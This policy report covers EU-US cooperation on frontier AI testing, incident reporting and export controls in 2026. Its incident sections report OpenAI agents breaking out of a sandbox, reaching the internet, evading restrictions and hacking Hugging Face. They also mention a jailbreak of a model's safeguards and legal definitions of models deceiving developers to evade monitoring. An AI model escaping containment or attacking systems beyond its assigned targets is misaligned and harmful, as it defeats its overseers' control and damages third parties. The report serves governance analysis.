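Deciding what to publish is easiest before anyone has seen the results, because afterwards one side may have something to hide. Canada's AI institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding material that could help an attacker, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

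### What the international network has done

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

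Its first joint exercise, a pilot in San Francisco in November 2024, ran one model on two testing platforms to see how the choice of software and method affected the results. On the American side, NIST published the report. The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom and presented in Paris in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the EU and France as participants but not the United States.

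The United States is also missing from the list for the third exercise, in July 2025. Its absence in February is weak evidence of Trump's policy, because he had been in office for only three weeks. Its absence in July is stronger evidence, although the American institute had just been renamed and given a new mission.

The findings on agents were worrying. In the tests on fraud and leaks, one model acted safely at most about 57% of the time in any language, and the other at most about 35%, compared with up to about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. The network warned that the dataset was small and that the two exercises used different models and topics. It kept the models' names secret because it wanted to improve testing methods rather than rate particular products. Regulators could therefore use the exercise to learn how to test agents, but not to identify risky ones.

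The United States is still a member of the network, which met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping logs. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so American technical work still reaches the AI Office, even if through a group of ten members.

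### CAISSI's tests and its British partner

CAISSI's best asset is the access developers give it to unreleased models. Some of the testing can take place in classified facilities. CAISI, as the centre was then called, said in May 2026 that experts from across the government could take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions. A developer that signs up therefore deals with much of the US national security establishment as well as a standards body.

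Britain is the United States' closest partner in testing. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. In 2026 Microsoft signed separate agreements with both institutes. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the work with CAISI includes shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, while the British agreement covers dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards work.

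Even this relationship depended on the White House. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. UK AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not share Claude Mythos 5.1 with it.

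The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is good news for Europeans, but the White House was able to interrupt an ally's testing without a law or a published rule, and it could do the same to the AI Office's voluntary arrangements.

The office behind the request has since changed leaders. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force, replaced Sean Cairncross in November and will serve until the Senate votes on a permanent director. European officials can now ask one person for an assurance about testing, but if he refuses, they can't turn to the other office because he leads both.

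### Have CAISSI and the AI Office worked together?

There is no public evidence that CAISI and the AI Office have jointly tested a model or directly exchanged test results since January 2025. They may have had private contacts, and both belong to the network, where they have had the chance to discuss methods. But nothing public suggests that the dialogue they began in 2024 has led to work on a particular model.

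On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until 22 February. The AI Office needs to measure uplift when it assesses whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it could send comments and offer to try out the method.

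### How much testing Europe can do

The AI Office has some practical experience with joint testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the Office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests and that it helped analyse the transcripts. But running public exercises on open models is much easier than designing new tests for an unreleased commercial model.

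The AI Office's resources are modest for that job. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting European AI. The Commission also invited bids that year for about 9 million euros of outside technical help on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That money has to last several years, while UK AISI has far more to spend every year.

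France can add expertise through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which it created in early 2025 by linking existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA's advice to the network on working with limited resources would suit the AI Office. It recommends first identifying the decision a test should inform and the results that would change that decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

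The EU's lack of access to models before release is a bigger gap than its lack of staff. When OpenAI offered access to its cyber model in May, the Commission had not decided which EU bodies would use it and gave no details of how it would keep that access secure, according to The Decoder. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had obtained access after about three months. Tests that start three months late can still find dangers, but attackers may have found them by then.

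The Commission can now demand access to models, though its authority over those still in testing is disputed. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could see a model early without taking a copy to Europe, which might reassure American security officials. However, a company would probably have to agree, and a small team could come to depend on the company hosting it.

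Martino Lena argues that access alone would not let the Office see some important choices a company makes, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Joint testing would help, because two laboratories can't agree on a protocol without writing these choices down.

### Should testing continue while politics is hostile?

Technical work has continued through the worst political years so far, and the German Marshall Fund names the network as a suitable place for Europeans to keep working with the United States. Both governments can keep their views on regulation and still want to know whether a model can break into a power company. Joint tests also cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and scientists who already know each other can work faster in an emergency.

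A sceptic can reply that test results are of little use unless someone acts on them, and CAISSI cannot order a developer to fix anything. The AI Office can, so in principle its legal powers complement CAISSI's early access to models well. But combining the two could make developers less willing to cooperate. A company gives CAISSI a model without safeguards because it expects advice. If the results could lead to a European fine of 3% of its turnover, its lawyers might tell it to stop sharing such models.

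The Office should therefore agree not to use joint results directly as evidence against a company. If a joint test revealed a serious danger, the Office could open its own evaluation under the AI Act and repeat the test. That would take longer, but CAISI would be less likely to lose the access that makes it a useful partner.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the US government measures models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The EU and the United States agreed in 2007 to protect each other's classified information, but the agreement doesn't oblige either side to release any. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

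Some useful tests are secret but not classified. In October, CAISSI and the company Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, and the best were about 67% accurate. Models often answered a question even when they recognised that it might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If Scale agreed, CAISSI could share the questions with the AI Office in confidence, or run the test on a model the Office chose.

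It is reasonable to doubt CAISI's neutrality, because it has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation and is growing closer to the White House. Americans could similarly doubt the neutrality of the AI Office, which might like to find problems that justify its powers. Neither side has to trust the other's motives if it can repeat the other's test. But repeating tests doesn't help when a partner withholds an awkward result, and CAISI has published no model assessments since the administration stopped it in June.

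On balance, testing together is worth continuing as long as the AI Office doesn't count on it. The Office should plan its own laboratory to work without American help, which could end at any time.

### A first project

A first joint project should need as little permission as possible. CAISI and the AI Office could take two capable models that anyone can download and test whether an agent given a hacking exercise attacks only its assigned targets. OpenAI's agents went beyond theirs when they broke into Hugging Face, and both governments have reason to worry that this could happen again. The tests would run on a closed network with invented targets, so neither side would need classified material or a developer's consent.

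Each office would write half of, say, 100 tasks. Both would run all of them with the same settings, without seeing each other's results, and then exchange complete transcripts. They would publish a joint report within six months of agreeing the protocol. If one side didn't approve the report by then, the other could publish its own results. UK AISI, as the network's coordinator, could keep a copy of the protocol and help settle technical disagreements.

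The offices should also decide in advance how big a difference needs explaining. If each ran the 100 tasks once and the agent stayed within its targets about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between their results. With ten runs of each task, that gap falls to between four and five points. A larger gap would suggest that the laboratories had not run the test in the same way.

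The project would have failed if:

- the offices had not agreed a protocol after three months;
- either side shared its scores but not its transcripts;
- their results differed by more than chance and they could not find out why;
- the White House or the Commission blocked the joint report;
- they had not begun a second test, on an unreleased model, within a year of the report.

The fourth condition is the best test of the current administration. CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, so it could probably agree on a protocol, but a joint report would also contain results. The last condition is meant to prevent a repeat of the Trade and Technology Council, whose experts finished a glossary but never tested a model. If the project failed, the AI Office could still use the same tasks with Britain, France and the network's other members, or in the G7 testing group that France has proposed.

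## Reporting AI incidents across the Atlantic

People can only test for dangers they have thought of. When a model causes harm in a way nobody anticipated, governments need to hear about it quickly. The rules on who must tell them differ widely between the EU, the US states and the US federal government. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful case for comparing them because its main dates are public.

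### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products because it expected the models to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. But the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and got onto the internet (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosted data related to the benchmark they were trying to solve.

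The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI published a fuller report on 26 August. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents carried out much of the hack within 13 hours and downloaded source code and private code databases. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model did most of the hacking. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during tests. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation run.

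### Who must tell whom, and by when

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises what counts as serious: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

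The Act requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for its signatories. The table lists those deadlines, from the safety chapter that the European Commission (2025) published, alongside the American ones.

| Rule | Event | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
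| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Same | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death of a person | Same | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | Same | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
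| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US federal law | No general duty | Nobody | None |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must also report if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and any steps the company has taken or recommends to the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution.

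California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the EU's serious incident. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the state laws define it;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

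The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, is one of the bills that would fill the gap in federal law. But Lee and Hedlin, in Delo, describe the federal proposals on incident reporting as stalled. The 48-hour request from House Democrats is not legally binding.

### The deadlines applied to July

Counting from OpenAI's finding on 20 July gives these dates:

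| Rule | Deadline | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No fixed date | Disputed, because the main model was not on the market |
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Probably, since OpenAI had signed, but it could raise the same objection |
| SB 53 | 4 August | Only if the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls fits the fourth category |
| RAISE Act | 23 July | No, because the law was not yet in force |
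| Federal law | None | No |

The date on which the Code's five-day deadline started is open to argument. If Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July had given OpenAI good reason to suspect its own agents, the deadline would have been 21 July. The escapes in May would not have started a deadline by themselves if they caused no serious harm, which the Code calls a "near miss". A company must update its risk report to the AI Office if near misses seriously undermine its reasons for considering the model safe, but the two-to-fifteen-day deadlines don't apply.

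OpenAI's lawyers would have two good arguments that the Act imposed no duty to report. The first is that the Act excludes models still in research and development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion in both the article on the Act's scope and the definition of a general-purpose model. The second is that the incident wasn't serious enough, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording. The Commission would then have to show, for example, that stealing source code was serious harm to property.

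The Commission also has good arguments. *Recital 115*, in the Act's preamble, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, though a recital can only help a court interpret the law and cannot create a duty that the articles exclude. The Code gives the Commission a stronger argument against companies that signed it, because they promised to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI also could not rely on the research exclusion for the model's part in the attack, and the Code covers versions with their safeguards removed.

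Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. That seems the best reading. If an accident involved only an unreleased model at a company that had not signed the Code, the AI Office might have no clear right to a report, however serious the danger.

California's law applies whether or not a model has been released, but its definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle to requiring a report. As far as is known, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold of $1 billion. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on reaching the internet and messaging each other, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, that the test was not designed to provoke this, and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. So California,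 which has the best-known American law on frontier AI, may have had no right to a report either.

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission quickly anyway. Officials said it had briefed them before its incident became public. If they meant before OpenAI's own announcement, the briefing probably came within about a day of the finding on 20 July. That would have been faster than the Code required, although an informal briefing doesn't have to contain everything the Code lists.

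Companies don't always follow up with a formal report. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had not filed one on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission could remove much of this doubt by publishing examples of reportable incidents, including one that involves an unreleased model.

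### What the Commission has asked the companies

About six weeks after the attack, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the requests had gone to companies in the US, Europe and Asia, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be slightly too late.

The Commission made the requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already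 voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models in a speech there. A system built around two companies' voluntary briefings therefore looks too narrow.

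The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday 6 November. It asked:

- how many incidents had happened, and which had affected Europe;
- which models were involved;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

ECO reports that Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests and the Office was analysing the replies. By early December, neither side had published answers to the November questions. The Commission has not said publicly whether the questions were another formal request under Article 91, with the same threat of a fine.

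### What stops governments from passing reports on

**European confidentiality rules.** Article 78 of the AI Act protects the reports that companies send to the AI Office, including any trade secrets in them. Authorities must follow EU and national law on confidentiality, but this "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement" (Article 78, quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The blog criticises Article 78 for leaning too far towards secrecy in practice. Before the AI Office sends a company's report to Washington, it must be sure that Article 78 allows this, and a company that objected could go to court. The Office should therefore settle the legal conditions and agree written confidentiality terms with the American agency well before an emergency.

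In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code urged the Office to use its "unique insights" in close collaboration with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets and keeping security risks in mind.

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises it. Officials who break it must lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. No federal law on AI incidents provides that authorisation, so a cautious official at CAISI would probably send nothing to the EU without the company's consent. California's law on AI incidents doesn't mention sharing reports with foreign bodies, though New York's might allow it. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without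 company names. European officials could read it, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

If American intelligence agencies investigate an incident, they may classify their findings and would not have to share them with the EU. The Code lets signatories redact parts of a risk report where their national security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions required by EU law. An American developer could therefore be required to give the AI Office information that its own government had told it to keep secret. It would almost certainly obey its own government, so the Commission should agree with Washington in advance on how to handle such conflicts.

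**Fear of enforcement.** Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expected a report to trigger punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where a company sometimes finds a defect that customers and regulators cannot see. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it carries no promise of immunity. As with test results, the problem would get worse if everything a company told Washington went straight to Brussels.

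Companies have reasons to report incidents even without a legal duty. Hugging Face had discovered the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, so silence would have looked much worse than disclosure. Legal duties matter most when the victim can't report the incident. Nobody outside OpenAI had to find out about the escapes in May, though an early warning about those would have been the most useful.

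### A workable exchange

The US and the EU could start with a short, non-binding arrangement that covers only weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's AI Office would have more to share at first, because developers are legally required to report to it. The US could share what its intelligence and cybersecurity agencies learn about attacks, which no company report would contain.

The seven items in the Code's first report would make a good template for a common form because many American developers already have to prepare them. The form should also say whether the model is on the market, whether its agents are still running and which countries have victims. The OECD's common reporting framework could provide an international basis for the form. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said its incident rules seek to align with that framework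 "wherever possible". American officials might accept a form with the OECD's name on it more easily than one from the AI Office.

The form should include a box that the company can tick to let the authority receiving the report share it with the other authority. This would remove most of the difficulty with trade secrets. A company that refused could send a shorter version without technical details.

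**Severity levels.** Officials need to know at once whether to pick up the telephone or write a report:

| Level | Situation | Contact between the governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attack is continuing or its source is unknown, or there is a threat to life or critical infrastructure | Telephone call within two hours, written form within 24 hours |
| 2 | A serious breach is over and its source is known | Written form within 48 hours |
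| 3 | A near miss shows a new way round safeguards | Monthly technical summary without company names |

The times would start when one government learned of the incident. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would have been at level 1, because nobody had publicly identified the attacker. Both governments could have asked the leading developers that day to check whether their agents were involved. That might have led to OpenAI's finding in less than four days. The May escapes belonged at level 3, but a summary could have included them only if OpenAI had told somebody.

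**Contact points.** The EU's AI Office should take calls at any hour and pass warnings to the member states. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary has proposed a network of national contact points for when developers lose control of a model. In November, Finland and Estonia also called for an EU response plan for serious AI incidents. In Washington, the arrangement should name duty officers in both the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director rather than depend on Clayton, who currently leads both. CAISSI could handle the monthly summaries.

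**Limits on use.** Both governments would agree to:

- use a shared report to warn victims and contain the danger, not as evidence for a fine or lawsuit;
- demand the facts from the company under their own laws if they want to take action against it;
- keep the report away from trade negotiators and competing companies;
- ask the government that sent it before passing it to anyone else.

These limits would protect a company less than they seem to, because an AI Office official who has read a report will know what to ask for in the next Article 91 request. But a complete ban on follow-up would be worse, because a company could then protect itself from the Commission by reporting an incident to Washington.

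### How the exchange could fail

An incident exchange with the EU is most likely to fail because the US government has little to send. Lee and Hedlin note that, for the new incident channel between the US and China, a government has to get information from its own companies before it can share it. The same applies to an exchange with the EU. Unless Congress passes a reporting duty or the Force builds a system that companies use, the AI Office could end up sending most of the reports. The AI Office should accept this imbalance for a year, since a warning to American agencies can also protect Europeans, and then reconsider.

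Companies could also keep serious incidents out of the system by calling them near misses. Officials should compare companies' forms with reports from victims and the press, and ask a company to explain any large difference. Too many alerts would be a problem too, because duty officers would soon stop treating calls as urgent if every failed escape from a sandbox led to one.

A leak could end the exchange within days. If a newspaper published a confidential report from the AI Office, companies would tell regulators as little as possible, and the Commission would struggle to defend further transfers under Article 78. The governments should therefore begin by sharing only reports that contain no model weights, source code or instructions an attacker could reuse.

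The White House could also suspend the exchange without notice, as it briefly did with British testing. The AI Office should therefore never let a company skip its European report because it has already reported the incident to the US government.

The two sides should hold a drill in January 2027, before the Force's term ends on 12 February, and another in March to see who responds after it has ended. After a year, they should count how many serious incidents each side first learned about from the other, from a company or from the press. If they still learned of most incidents first from the press, the exchange would not be working.

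## Access to American models and US export controls

Europeans need warnings about dangerous American models, but they also depend on American models for their work, including defence against hackers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most capable models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The order, which lasted 18 days, is the clearest evidence so far of Washington's power to restrict access to frontier AI.

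### From the directive to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was released to a small group of partners, who use it to find security flaws before attackers do.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled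 both models for all customers that evening.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on less capable models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every one it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stands to benefit from that result, though it also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

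Other accounts cite concerns about China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but notes that the report has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's own complaint is that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

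Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model offered to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

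Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US institutions; international partners still waiting |

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw his letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing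 power for joint research.

The government thus used export controls to get one company to promise a kind of incident reporting, but only to American officials.

### How the letter worked, and why it reached allies

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a tool that normally lets the Commerce Department stop a risky sale without writing a new rule. It works in four steps:

1. The department finds an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a hostile country's military intelligence service.
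2. It informs the seller by letter that certain exports now need a licence.
3. The seller has to stop those exports at once or risk penalties.
4. The seller can apply for a licence or persuade the department to change its mind.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains what was new about the order. The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he required a licence for every foreigner. He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees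 in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it so quickly that a court may never settle the question.

Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). A German engineer in San Francisco therefore needed a licence, just as a bank in Frankfurt did.

Including allies in the ban has some logic, because a ban on Chinese customers alone wouldn't stop a Chinese group from reaching a model through a customer in South Korea, if that is what officials fear. But this argument supports checks on particular customers better than a ban on all foreigners. By 26 June Lutnick had moved towards such checks, with a second letter that let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos. The German engineer could now use it if an approved American company employed him, but the bank in Frankfurt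 still could not.

American customers lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could cut off Europeans but not Americans. That order would do much less damage to American business, so the government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

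A repeat of the June letter could also conflict with the AI Act. The AI Office has since gained the power to demand access to a model, but its officials are foreigners too, so the letter's wording would cover them. The developer would need an American licence before it could give them access. Without one, it would risk prosecution in the United States for complying and a fine in Europe for refusing.

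### Europe's reaction at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, within days of the shutdown. On 17 June, Ursula von der Leyen told them, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei present, that "the U.S. and EU need to be strong partners in AI". She argued that each side uses the other's technology and that their financial systems are connected, so both benefit if citizens and companies can safely use the best models. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* adds that, before the shutdown, the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA did not get access until September.

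President Emmanuel Macron of France was blunter, calling the American reaction to the danger of frontier models "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed officials' recognition of that danger (Newsday, 2026). He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products can be switched off. He wanted security agencies to cooperate first, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

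Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access to American models a "kill switch". They saw it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

### A government that will intervene, but alone

The June directive showed within hours that an administration opposed to AI regulation would stop a model already on sale, which a sceptic in Brussels could have doubted until then. It also led Anthropic to change the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found.

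The administration could sometimes limit access to a model without a formal order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told the government who they were.

An AI Office official who worries about a dangerous model should therefore take the Commerce Department seriously as a regulator, although its legal power is narrower than it looked in June. The department can control foreigners' access to a model, but the directive gave it no power over Americans' use or a developer's internal tests with American staff. A similar order would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

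The way the government acted damaged trust more than the decision itself did. Lutnick sent a private letter without warning allies, and there was no published standard for what made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe again. The US government failed the test of predictable access. Hoefer warns that when a government makes policy through individual actions like this one, each becomes a precedent, and together they can start to work like a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on.

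The lack of stated reasons also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also describes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as having resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But OpenAI faced restrictions too, despite having no such feud with the government, so a grudge cannot be the whole explanation.

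The US can fairly argue that officials who believe attackers can misuse a widely available model don't have weeks to consult 27 governments. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that the government had addressed its concerns within two weeks. The European Commission can also impose an emergency ban, but it acts under a published law, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and a European ban leaves Americans free to use the model.

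### Notice, trusted partners and European capacity

The easiest remedy would be to notify allies. The Commerce Department could call the Commission and ENISA when it sends a directive to a company, and explain its reasons in writing within a few days. Earlier notice would be risky in an emergency, because a leak could prompt attackers to use the model as much as possible before it became unavailable. When there is no emergency, the department could give 30 days' notice.

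With a telephone call, European companies whose software uses Fable automatically could have switched to another model before something broke, although the call would not have kept Fable running. Companies can partly prepare for such a switch now by listing which of their systems depend on which models.

**Trusted-partner access** would let approved European organisations keep using a model that the US government has restricted. The 26 June letter is the obvious starting point, but its list of approved organisations was poor protection. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", as Axios reported. A list that Europeans could rely on would need:

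- published criteria for joining;
- equal eligibility for organisations in all 27 member states, to avoid splitting the single market as the January 2025 chip rule would have done;
- written reasons before the department removes anyone, except in an emergency;
- a standing licence for the AI Office and ENISA to test restricted models.

The US government would reasonably want something in return, such as checks on who owns an organisation and records of who uses the model. Some European companies with Chinese shareholders or suppliers would probably fail such checks.

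Both remedies would work better with a public standard for when to restrict a model. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could define the technical features that concern it and publish them in an existing export-control category for newly controlled products. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The companies benefit from low scores, so CAISI and the AI Office should test the scale on past cases before either relies on it.

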